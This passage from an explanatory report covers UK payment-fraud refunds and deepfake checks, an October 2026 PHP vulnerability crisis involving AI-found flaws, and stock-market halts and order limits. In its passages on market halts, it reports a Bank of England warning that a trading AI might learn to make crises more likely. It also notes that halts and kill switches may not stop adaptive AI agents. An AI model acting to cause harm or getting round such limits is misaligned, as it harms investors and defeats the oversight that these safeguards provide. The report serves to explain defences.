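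Australian victims have no automatic right to a refund. They can get compensation if a company failed in its duties, but they may have to argue over whether the bank, the phone company or the platform was at fault. The British rule spares victims that argument but makes only the payment industry pay. UK Finance objects that 66% of APP cases in 2025 began online, and wants technology companies to contribute. Its members would benefit from sharing the cost, and those online cases made up only 32% of losses, but UK Finance is right that banks see the fraud late. Neither law makes the developer of a voice-cloning tool pay, whose liability is a separate question.

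### Checking the payment or checking the face

Like the defences against phishing, most checks on payments work whether or not the criminal used AI. A name check compares the name the payer entered with the name on the account, and a realistic imitation does not affect the result. Nor does it affect whether a call-back reaches the real finance chief.

British figures offer some support for this approach. UK Finance says AI helps criminals mimic celebrities, friends and relatives, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026). Yet losses to "CEO fraud", the kind that Arup suffered, fell by 53% in 2025, to £5.6 million, and losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff fell by 18%. The fall in CEO fraud is weak evidence about the largest attacks, because there were only 197 cases and a single loss like Arup's would have more than quadrupled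 that £5.6 million total. Victims of CEO fraud got back 20% of their money.

Some bank checks depend on whether a voice or face is real. UK Finance credits voice recognition with helping to reduce fraud in telephone banking, but criminals can use a good voice clone to attack that safeguard. Two fraud-prevention companies write in a foreword to UK Finance's report that criminals also use fake faces to pass identity checks when they open accounts. Criminals can then use the same technology to deceive a victim and to open the account that receives his money.

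Alternatively, banks can try to detect the fake itself. Diel and colleagues (2024) combined 56 studies and found that people correctly told real from fake about 56% of the time, not reliably better than guessing. Detection software does well on laboratory collections but worse on material from the internet. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra and colleagues tested detectors on fakes that had circulated in 2024. Publicly available detectors scored 50% lower on video and 48% lower on audio than they had on older benchmarks, where the score measures how well a detector ranks fakes above genuine material. The best commercial products did better, classifying about 78% of videos and 89% of audio clips correctly, but still fell short of human forensic analysts.

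Newer detectors may have improved, but the fakes have improved too. As in DNA screening, false alarms would far outnumber real ones. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a company with 1,000 honest video calls a week would get 50 false alarms. An alarm could still be useful as one reason to make a call-back, as long as nobody treats the lack of an alarm as proof that the caller is genuine.

Provenance labels record where a file came from. One widely used system, Content Credentials, attaches a signed record of how the file was made or edited. The record can be lost when a platform processes an upload or someone screen-records the file. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with such a record to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was not real.

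Both the EU and China require labels on AI-generated content. Under the EU's AI Act, developers must make this content detectable by machines, and people who publish deepfakes must disclose them. These duties took effect in August 2026, but developers were given extra time to add markings to systems already on the market. China's rules, in force since September 2025, require visible or audible labels on content that could mislead people, as well as hidden labels in the file's data. Platforms must look for the hidden labels and warn users. A developer may leave off the visible label at a user's request, but must keep a record for at least six months.

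Honest companies will mostly comply with labelling rules, but a criminal running an open-weight model on his own computer can leave the labels out. A live video call may also have no file to check for a label. Labels could do more against fake investment adverts, which spread on large platforms and draw people into investment scams, the costliest type of APP fraud in Britain. But honest advertisers also use AI, so a label doesn't show that an advert is fraudulent.

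### Careless customers, delays and displaced fraud

People who expect a refund may take less care, or may invent a scam to claim one. So far there is little sign of either. Banks rejected about 3% of claims because customers had been too careless, and 0.5% by value because they had lied about being victims. Some firms suspect more false claims than they can prove. Low awareness may also partly explain the low rejection rates, since only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the refund rule existed. Carelessness could grow as more people hear about it.

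Delays matter most to someone who has to pay a large sum on time, such as a house buyer. Frontier found that banks mainly interrupt riskier payments, including transfers abroad and to cryptocurrency exchanges, and that use of Faster Payments kept growing. But its evaluation did not cover the law that allows longer holds, and total use can keep growing even if delays cause serious trouble for a few customers. Banks should probably accept more false alarms on a first payment of £50,000 to a stranger than on a £40 purchase.

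The evidence that criminals move elsewhere is stronger. Between 2023 and 2025, consumers' APP losses on payments abroad rose from £21 million to £60 million. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, by a rough estimate scaled up from 13 firms. Many of these cryptocurrency losses are already included in the total that Frontier found had fallen by £73 million. Comparing the two increases with that fall is therefore misleading, although together they exceed it. Cryptocurrency losses were also growing before the rule.

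Payments abroad are the bigger problem for the evaluation. Firms spend an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration because of the policy, so the £73 million reduction leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the rule caused the whole £39 million rise in fraud abroad, and if scams that victims have not yet reported fell at the same rate as the others, the result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier still thinks the policy is worthwhile, because fraud would probably have grown without it. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation for December 2026.

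### The five questions

1. Which step does it block? If the initial harm is money leaving the victim's account, then call-backs, second approvals, name checks and holds are defences. Freezing is a remedy. Reimbursement moves the loss from the victim to the banks, and reduces fraud only if it makes them improve the other checks.

2. Whom does it stop? The checks work best against criminals who redirect a payment meant for someone else. They are weaker when the victim trusts the criminal and wants to pay him, as in investment and romance scams. Large companies have to rely mainly on their own approval rules, because the British refund rule excludes them.

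3. What failure does it share with other layers? The deceived customer is often the common cause. The same person reads the warning, answers the bank's questions and decides whether to go on, and a criminal can coach him through all three. A second approver or a police order brings in someone else's judgement. Fake faces that defeat identity checks also make it easier to open accounts for the stolen money.

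4. How fast does it act? A name check takes seconds, which suits instant payments. A hold can last days, but it has to begin before the money leaves. Freezing is a race against the criminals' next transfer, and victims of investment scams usually enter it months too late.

5. How has anyone tested it, and at what cost? Britain has a before-and-after comparison covering most of the market, but no control group and little information yet on slow frauds. Companies could test their own staff with imitation calls and harmless payment requests. Besides the money that firms spend, honest customers put up with questions and delays, and Singapore's approach can cost them control of their accounts for months.

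## Repairing software before attackers use AI to exploit it

Checks on payments help when a criminal deceives someone, but a criminal can also break in by exploiting a flaw in the victim's software, and AI models have become good at finding such flaws. The safeguard is to repair the software first, which requires cooperation between the researchers who find a flaw, the people who maintain the software and the owners of every machine that runs it. In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites, made that cooperation unusually difficult.

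### How a repair reaches a computer

Someone who finds a flaw normally reports it privately to the software's maintainer, who confirms it and writes a repair, or patch. Many owners get their software from distributors that package it, so the maintainer often gives distributors the patch early, under an embargo that forbids publishing it before an agreed time. At that time, the maintainer describes the flaw publicly and releases the patch for owners to install. Security researchers call this process coordinated disclosure, and finders commonly allow 90 days for it. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) describes a private report as a head start, because the maintainer can check the problem and choose what to do before outsiders know.

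Releasing the patch ends the head start, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions to see what changed and work out what was wrong. Owners who have not installed the patch are therefore in more danger than before its release. According to Mynet's *Dünyayı alarma geçirmişti! 'PHP' krizinde çarpıcı detay*, Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, says most exploitation his company used to see came after someone had published a demonstration attack. He thinks the time between a patch and a working attack is shrinking, partly because AI tools speed up the analysis and let less skilled people build attacks.

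An owner's exposure is the time from when attackers first exploit a flaw to when the owner installs the patch, or zero if the owner installs it first. The table gives the exposure in days for three owners in two invented cases.

| Owner installs the patch | Attacks begin 2 days after release | Attacks begin 4 days before release |
|---|---|---|
| On the day of release | 0 | 4 |
| 7 days later | 5 | 11 |
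| 30 days later | 28 | 34 |

Faster installation shortens exposure in both cases, but in the second it can never remove the first four days.

### The PHP flaws, from August to October

The PHP project had known about the underlying weakness since 2024. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* recounts that, after an outside audit that year, a PHP developer noticed that PHP could mishandle its memory when memory ran short. Nobody had shown how to attack the weakness, so the team dealt with clearer problems first. Every proposed repair had a drawback, such as forcing changes on third-party extensions, and the developers could not agree on which to adopt. The project has since called the delay an organisational failure.

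On 30 July 2026, the Californian security firm Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's tools, at the Foundation's request. A Calif researcher and OpenAI's researchers each identified a practical attack on 11 August, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, began a separate investigation on 19 August and reported its findings five days later. The security consultant Daniel Card says in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* that a human decided where the AI should look, building on a similar bug from 2004.

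The repair required major changes to the core of PHP and took until 21 October, 71 days after Calif's discovery. Most of the trouble came in the last few days. The times below are in UTC. They come mainly from the PHP Foundation's account, as relayed by Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), and from Amazon's findings in Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.

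| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone tries to exploit the flaws on one of Amazon's decoy systems |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' official identification numbers start to spread online |
| 19:30 | The PHP project gives public notice and brings the release forward from 22 to 21 October |
| About 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of its attack working |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon's decoys begin to record further attempts |
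| About 05:00 | The network company Cloudflare starts blocking known attacks |
| 07:41 | Chainguard, a distributor, publishes repaired software early |
| 14:00 | PHP releases the patches |

Amazon discovered the attempt of 17 October only when it searched its records after the release. The attempt came through an anonymising network, which suggests a malicious attacker, but Amazon does not know how the attacker learned of the flaws or whether the attack would have worked on a real website. The attacker may have received leaked information or found the flaws independently. Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* points out that none of the known mistakes of 20 and 21 October explains the attempt, and there is no evidence that AI does.

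The embargo failed partly because people did not know it existed. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that a self-employed consultant who posted about the flaws on the forum Hacker News later apologised, explaining that a contact had told them there was no embargo. Early access lets distributors have their packages ready, but each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. If 50 recipients each had an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%.

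The Foundation was angriest with Chainguard, whose early release let attackers study the repaired software while most owners had nothing to install. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that he had consulted several researchers first and had released the fix to everyone, not just his customers. Amazon had already been recording attempts for more than five hours when Chainguard released the fix, so Chainguard did not start the attacks. Its release may still have helped attackers improve them during the six hours before the official release.

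### How many sites installed the patch

Patch installation was slow even before October. Censys, which scans the internet to see what software is in use, examined some 316,500 sites that ran the publishing software WordPress and showed their version numbers. Its report *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* found that only about 30% had a current PHP patch.

Censys at first counted about 45.7 million vulnerable PHP installations out of 119 million. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that the number later fell to around 29 million, a drop of about a million a day. Taken at face value, these figures mean that more than a third of the vulnerable installations were repaired in about two and a half weeks.

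Neither figure is reliable. Some suppliers repair an old version without changing its number, so a repaired server still looks vulnerable. Many administrators reacted to the news by hiding their version number, which can remove a server from the count without repairing it. Censys found that 62% of PHP servers did not report a version. The fall of nearly 17 million could therefore be higher or lower than the true number of repaired sites.

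Many owners could not simply install the official release. It covered PHP 8.2 to 8.5, but nearly 73% of installations ran versions that the project no longer supported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. The project published source code to fix some older versions, which volunteers and companies turned into packages. Customers of shared hosting companies had to wait for their host to apply the fix.

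PHP also runs inside other products, whose owners may not know it is there. On 22 October, Cisco was still investigating 31 products and cloud services and had cleared none, according to Help Net Security's *What the PHP2Shell vulnerability means for Fortinet, Cisco and Palo Alto customers* (2026). Fortinet had cleared 12 products and was checking another 12. Palo Alto Networks had confirmed that its firewalls, which control what enters a company's network, were vulnerable, but it had no repair ready.

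### What network companies blocked

A company that carries a website's traffic can filter out known attacks before they reach the server, which gives the owner more time to install a patch. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, Cloudflare turned on its filters for all customers, including non-paying ones, about nine hours before the release. Cloudflare's chief executive counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes and hundreds of thousands within two hours. The total then reached millions.

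These numbers show how quickly attackers responded, but little about the danger to any one site. Most of the activity Cisco's researchers saw was scanning. The security company Sophos reported a successful break-in at a customer, then withdrew the report after finding only scans and failed attempts, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*. Nobody has published an estimate of how many break-ins the filters prevented. Filters recognise attacks by their known forms, and Fortinet warned its customers that limits on web traffic do not replace a patch.

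### Shutdowns and confirmed break-ins

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations that could not repair a system at once to consider taking it offline, according to ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*. Many organisations took systems offline. TRT Haber's *PHP'deki güvenlik açığı nedeniyle dünya çapında çok sayıda site kapatıldı* reports that the Dutch government closed the sites citizens use to reach public services, and that Norway's education sector lost its login service. In Britain, 32 government services went offline, largely as a precaution. Australia's cyber agency took down the site that carried its advice on the flaws. To visitors, these deliberate closures looked the same as a successful attack.

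Three weeks after the release, there had been millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro. To succeed, an attacker must know the exact PHP build on the target server, which is hard to learn from outside. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reports that security researcher Adel Karimi recorded attackers taking control of one of his decoy systems, and that a second expert confirmed it. Other victims may not have noticed yet. The flaws could also expose passwords without giving an attacker control of the server, and stolen passwords can still work after the server is patched.

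The most serious known harm was to Palo Alto's customers. On 23 and 24 October, attackers took over 24 firewalls and one server that managed them, in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Three of the 25 belonged to a network affiliated with the US government, where the attackers gained lasting access to the internal system that manages user accounts. The security company Dream discovered the campaign and Palo Alto verified it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell*.

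Dream suspects a Chinese state group because of the attackers' targets and their use of Chinese tools, including the language models DeepSeek and Kimi. The tools are weak evidence, since anyone can download open-weight versions of those models. But the case does show that a capable attacker had access to AI models that no developer could switch off. The attackers had also prepared for nine specific versions of the firewall software. Such preparation is more useful against a mass-produced product than against ordinary web servers, because every copy of a given version of the product is the same.

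Some firewall owners could not have installed a patch in time. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell erreicht Palo-Alto-Firewalls* reports that patches for some versions were not due until 29 and 30 October. To gain full control, the attackers combined the PHP flaws with a flaw in the firewall's operating system that had been public since May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Palo Alto Fixes Fragnesia Kernel Bug Chained With PHP2Shell in Firewall Attacks* reports that Palo Alto released its patch for the operating system flaw on 25 November.

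### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut, a program organisations use to manage their printers, got much less public attention than PHP. In the campaign against it, the first intrusion came less than four hours after the attacker began preparing, and the campaign reached at least 395 organisations. Those four hours measure the attacker's speed, so they aren't comparable with the time between PHP's release and the attacks that followed. But they show that overnight updates may help little, because an attack prepared in the morning can succeed before the next update runs.

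The numbers of victims are not directly comparable either, because one is a count of organisations and the other of servers. Still, a flaw in obscure office software can do more widespread harm than a flaw that prompts warnings from heads of government. The harm may depend more on how easily attackers can repeat the attack on new victims than on how many machines contain the flaw.

### Giving defenders a head start

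AI developers have started giving defenders their strongest tools first. Calif's audit was part of OpenAI's programme Patch the Planet. OpenAI calls the period before attackers have similar tools the "Defender's Window", a term it introduced after its own agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives defenders early access to its model Claude Mythos, and the United States has a platform for organised defence called Gold Eagle. These efforts use the time open models take to catch up with closed ones, which AISI put at four to seven months for hacking. PHP's 71 days were shorter than that, but the first known attempt came on day 67.

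Finding flaws is no longer the slowest part of repairing software. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee, its executive director, and 14 mostly part-time contractors. Since July the PHP project has published 15 flaws, but it has also handled more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce, according to @IT. Its developers used Claude Mythos and an OpenAI tool to help check reports, while people judged the results and chose the repairs. The Foundation says it could not have put several people on this work full time without its existing funding. A programme that pays only for more searching could leave such a team worse off.

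The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of protection. An unrepaired flaw is still dangerous, and a patch protects only the owners who install it. Programmes like Glasswing would be easier to judge if they tracked each flaw until owners installed the patch, though the Censys figures show how hard that is.

### Which flaws can wait

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) argues that most flaws can safely wait to be patched. That is a sensible response to a flood of flaws found by AI. Installing a patch can interrupt a service or break something else, and a hospital that treats every patch as an emergency may be late installing an urgent one. The small number of confirmed break-ins in October gives the argument some support, even for flaws with a severity score of 9.2 out of 10.

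It is hard to know which flaws belong to the majority. PHP's developers decided in 2024 that their memory problem could wait, which was reasonable because nobody knew how to attack it then. The Wiz researcher Sagi Tzadik said no attacker could have used it, "at least, not a human one". Someone has to review old decisions like this as AI models improve, and CISA now has fewer staff to help others do that.

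Bad information makes the sorting harder. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 says people used AI to write many of the demonstration attacks that circulated in October but lacked the skill to make them work, and that these attacks added to the panic. He advises organisations to judge risk more by signs that an attack has succeeded, such as a web server starting unexpected programs, than by the number of attempts.

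### Measures that work before a repair exists

The simplest way to protect systems against flaws that nobody has found is to put fewer of them within an attacker's reach. The Palo Alto attackers needed a firewall whose management page was open to the internet. According to the company, only about 0.02% of its customers' devices were exposed this way and affected. If only one dedicated internal machine can reach the page, the flaw's severity score drops from 9.2 to 5.2, even without a patch. Owners could have made that change years earlier, with little downside beyond some inconvenience to administrators.

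Separating networks limits what an attacker can reach from the first machine they break into. A public website, for example, rarely needs access to payroll or to the system that manages staff accounts. Separation is more work than closing one page, because someone has to find out which connections the organisation actually uses. Each exception also weakens it. Strict separation would not have prevented the takeover of the firewalls, but it might have kept the attackers away from the government organisation's user accounts.

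Tested recovery prepares an organisation for an attack that succeeds. The organisation keeps backups that an intruder cannot alter, and practises rebuilding its systems and replacing stolen passwords. Recovery works whatever flaw the attacker used, but it cannot make stolen documents secret again. Howard Hughes of the security company LRQA suggests that organisations also test whether their plans work without notice, since most plans assume a warning before the patch arrives.

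Patching is still necessary. A web shop has to stay reachable from the internet because it serves strangers, and an attacker who already has a foothold can use old flaws to go further. But when attacks begin before a patch exists, as they apparently did with PHP, reducing exposure to the internet helps at a time when faster patching cannot.

### Attackers or defenders

AI helps both attackers and defenders find software flaws, but defenders have to repair every machine, while an attacker needs only one that is still vulnerable. Most PHP installations are past the end of support, so attackers have many potential targets. Each published patch also helps attackers find the flaw it fixes and exploit it on machines that have not been updated, so quickly patching many old flaws may at first endanger the owners who are slowest to update.

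Attackers would probably have found the PHP flaw sooner or later, with no patch ready, even without the AI-assisted research that showed how to use it. The flaw had been practically harmless for years before that research, so the research could fairly be blamed for the danger if nobody else had been likely to succeed. But Wiz found its own route within days of starting, and someone was trying to exploit the flaws before their release. OpenAI's same-day discovery is weaker evidence, because Calif was using OpenAI's tools and may have followed a similar path.

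Defenders may gain ground in the longer term because old flaws run out. Jake Williams of the security firm Hunter Strategy expects more of them to surface but says "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit". Suppose a program contains 1,000 hidden flaws, defenders repair half of the remaining ones each year, and programmers add 50 new ones. The total falls to 550 after one year and 325 after two, then settles at 100. If AI-written code doubled the number of new flaws, the total would settle at 200. Developers can search new code before they release it, an advantage attackers do not have, although a model may overlook mistakes made by a similar model.

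That calculation applies to the maintainer's copy of the program. Installed copies improve only when their owners update them, and some owners never do. For now, AI probably helps attackers more than defenders at organisations with old software and exposed systems. Well-run organisations with automatic updates may already be better off, since defenders found the PHP flaws and had a repair ready within hours of the first public leak of technical detail. Repairing old flaws will give other organisations the same advantage only if they replace software that no longer receives repairs.

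### The five questions

1. Which step does it block? If the initial harm is a break-in, an embargo is avoidance, because it keeps attackers from learning about the flaw. Patches, filters and closed management pages are defences. Separated networks and recovery are remedies.

2. Whom does it stop? Patches and filters work best against criminals who reuse published attacks on whatever they can find. They are weaker against a group that prepares for a specific product before its repair is ready, and they do nothing about an intruder with a stolen password.

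3. What failure does it share with other layers? The same PHP code ran in websites and in the firewalls that guard networks, so one mistake weakened two layers. Many organisations also depend on a few network companies for filtering, and on maintainers with very few staff. Closing access to a management page does not depend on anyone finding the flaw.

4. How fast does it act? Cloudflare's filters were running within about 14 hours of the first leak. PHP's patch took 71 days to write, and many owners will take months or years to install it. An owner can take a site offline in minutes, but only for as long as its users can manage without it.

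5. How has anyone tested it, and at what cost? October 2026 was an unplanned test, and the records are poor, with no reliable count of repaired sites or prevented break-ins. The costs included closed public services and a night of emergency work for engineers in Japan. Organisations can test themselves more cheaply by asking authorised attackers to try an unrepaired machine and then rebuilding it from a backup.

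## Trading halts and order limits on stock exchanges

Stock exchanges have to limit the damage from faulty trading programs before anyone can find and fix the flaw, so they restrict what a firm can order and halt trading when prices move too far, whatever the cause. US exchanges adopted the first market-wide halts in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones share index fell 22.6% in a day, which gives these limits a longer record than most others on automated systems.

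The programs behind the two best-known failures followed rules that programmers had written. The failures therefore show how the limits work against fast, faulty software, but not how they would work against an AI agent that adapts to the limits.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures trading, investigated the crash. Their staff published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The Dow had already fallen about 2.5% that day. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in shares. E-minis are futures whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company's program aimed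 to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The mutual fund's program sold faster because the volume was high, even though few other buyers remained. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of that size had taken the company more than five hours.

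At 2:45:28, after a sharp drop, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate on behalf of the exchange, said that trading restarted at 1,056.75 points and the price reached 1,097 within three minutes, a rise of nearly 4%. The regulators' staff found that selling pressure eased and buying interest increased during the pause. The mutual fund's program was still selling as prices recovered, so the pause worked without anyone identifying the program or switching it off.

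Individual shares had no such pause. Many firms' computers stopped trading when prices became abnormal, and some orders were matched with placeholder offers that nobody had expected to be accepted. Shares sold for as little as a cent or as much as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60% away from what they had been moments earlier. The market-wide halt did not take effect because it required a 10% fall in the Dow, which fell about 9%, according to the exchanges' *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

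*The Flash Crash* found that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash and had traded in the same way as on the previous three days, although most financial advisers in a survey it quotes blamed computers and high-frequency trading. The traders' usual behaviour can still make a fall worse when other buyers have left, so inspecting each program for faults might not have prevented the crash.

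### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital, which handled about 10% of US share trading, sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a software update. A technician copied new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched this function on. When customers' orders arrived with that signal, the eighth server ran the old function. The function should have stopped after trading enough shares, but programmers had moved the counter that tracked those shares in 2005 and never retested the function.

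The server turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, employees tried to fix the system while it was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven good servers, which made those servers run the old function too.

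The SEC found that Knight did not compare the orders leaving its system with those entering it, and had no automatic block on orders that took the firm past a capital limit and no procedure for when staff should disconnect. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a limit that blocked orders could have stopped the server almost immediately. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings.

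### Four layers of limits

The SEC brought its first case under the Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010, against Knight. The rule covers the first layer, a broker's checks on orders before they reach the market. Brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and those that look like mistakes or duplicates. A broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. Five months before the failure, Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply.

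The second layer is a kill switch, which cancels a firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones. Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have one. The switch cannot undo completed trades, and it may leave a firm holding shares it was about to sell, so staff may hesitate to use it. But an automatic switch could shut down a healthy firm on a hectic day.

Price bands on individual shares are the third layer. For large companies' shares above $3, the band usually extends 5% either side of a reference price, which is based on the average price over the previous five minutes. For most other shares above $3, it is 10%. Bands are wider for cheaper shares and for many shares near the close. Trades cannot take place outside the band. If the market for a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

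The last layer halts the whole market when the S&P 500 falls too far below its previous close.

| Fall | Index level if it last closed at 7,000 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 6,510 | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | 6,090 | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | 5,600 | The market closes for the day |

Each of the first two halts can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards.

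Suppose a faulty program keeps selling shares in a large company at $100. A $2 million limit at the broker stops it after 20,000 shares. If that check fails, the price band prevents trades below $95, and trading pauses unless buyers return. The market-wide halt offers no further protection because, if the company makes up 1% of the S&P 500, a 5% fall in its shares lowers the index by only 0.05%.

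Price bands can also fail to stop a steady fall, because the reference price falls too. A share losing 1% a minute would stay about 2% to 4% below its reference price and never reach the limit of a 5% band, but would lose 26% in half an hour. For ordinary trading hours, the exchanges' *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to recalibrate the bands. The exchanges expected to start overnight trading on 6 December 2026, with new bands due the same day, but they said in their LULD Plan filing that overnight trading could begin without the new bands.

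### What the halts did in March 2020

As the COVID-19 pandemic spread, US markets reached the 7% threshold on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. The MWCB Working Group, a group of exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, advised by trading firms, concluded that the halts calmed the market without harming it. Price quotes became steadier after trading resumed. All S&P 500 shares reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and the index never reached the 13% threshold.

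The group was judging rules that its own members operate, and nobody can observe how the same days would have gone without halts. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices are often unsettled, so some of the calming might have happened anyway. MIT finance professor Hui Chen saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" before the halts and thinks the market would probably have been fine without them, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*.

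### When traders rush to beat a halt

A trader who expects a halt may sell early to avoid being stuck with shares while bad news arrives. If many traders do this, they push prices towards the threshold and make the halt more likely. This is called the magnet effect.

Chen and three colleagues built a model of a market with and without a halt, then compared its predictions with trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As prices approached the threshold, their volatility rose at an accelerating rate, and further falls became more likely. The results fit the magnet effect, but large falls usually come with alarming news, which can also make prices volatile.

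Studies of March 2020 disagree about whether traders rushed to sell as prices neared the halt threshold, known as the magnet effect. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that price falls seemed to speed up towards the threshold. The exchanges' trade body, WFE, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group also rejected the magnet effect, partly because prices fell below the 7% threshold after trading resumed but did not go on to 13%. That is some evidence about the second threshold, but little about whether people had rushed to sell before the first.

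In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute trading halt at a 5% fall and a closure for the rest of the day at 7%. The market reached these limits on two of the first four trading days, and the government withdrew the system within days. Once trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market until the next day, so investors had a strong reason to sell at once. The United States had a similar problem in October 1997, when trading halted at a 4.5% fall and then closed at about 7%. It then raised its thresholds considerably.

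Chen recommends wider thresholds in markets where prices normally move more, and says regulators should also look for direct signs of disorder. South Korea's threshold may now be too tight. Its main market stops for 20 minutes after an 8% fall, and The Korea Times' *Tech rout triggers trading halt for KOSPI stocks for 20 minutes* (2026) counted the year's ninth halt on 15 October. The totals in India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026) imply only six halts in all the years before 2026. But the nine halts could also reflect an exceptional year. In October investors were selling because of doubts about the AI boom and high US inflation, not because of a software fault.

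### When many firms use similar AI models

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and react alike in a crisis, making price falls worse. It also said an AI model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. In a March 2025 report, IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, listed dependence on a few AI suppliers among the risks. Neither body based its warning on a crash that AI agents had already caused.

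Limits on individual firms do little about this kind of common-cause failure. If 200 firms each have a $50 million limit and their models all start selling at once, they can sell $10 billion without any firm breaking its limit. That is more than twice the sale that preceded the flash crash. Price bands and market-wide halts would still take effect, because they depend on prices rather than on any one firm's behaviour.

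A pause may not change the trading models' decisions. In 2010, a five-second pause gave buyers time to return, but an advisory committee thought so short a pause could be insufficient after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* says long halts are designed for humans, since computers do not need 15 minutes to hold an auction. If firms only rerun similar models on the same news during a halt, they will probably still want to sell. A long halt is more useful if people review the decision or traders with different methods enter the market.

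Some exchanges restrict automated orders as a group. South Korea suspends certain program orders for five minutes when index futures move sharply. It did so at 10:23 a.m. on 7 July 2026, but the whole market still had to halt at 1:51 p.m. MGR Online's *ตลท.สั่งหยุดการซื้อขายหลักทรัพย์ชั่วคราวก่อนปิดตลาดภาคเช้า หลังหุ้นไทยร่วง 117 จุด* (2026) reports that in March, Thailand's exchange asked its members to stop program trading for the rest of the day after an 8% fall. Such measures require exchanges to know which orders are automated. The Korean rule covers program trading linked to index futures, so it probably wouldn't cover an AI agent trading individual stocks through a customer's ordinary account.

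### Where halts can work

Halts work on stock exchanges partly because orders have to pass through a venue that can refuse them, but coordination between venues is imperfect. In March 2020, staff at the Chicago exchange stopped futures trading by hand after a conference call, about a minute after each share halt began, and roughly 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. US funds that hold Korean shares can keep trading when Seoul halts, according to UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026).

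Exchanges also have a clear measurement, since the S&P 500 is recalculated every second and anyone can check whether it has fallen 7%. They can cancel some bad trades afterwards, but Knight still had to bear the loss on its unwanted positions.

Most other harms from AI agents lack these conditions. An agent that breaks into companies' networks acts in many places at once, so blocking it in one doesn't stop it, just as shutting off one data centre doesn't stop a program that can run in another. There is no agreed threshold for too much damage, and nobody can cancel the theft of a document as an exchange can cancel a trade. Order limits are easier to copy than halts, because a company can cap the money an agent spends, the emails it sends or the files it deletes in an hour without understanding why it takes those actions.

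### The five questions

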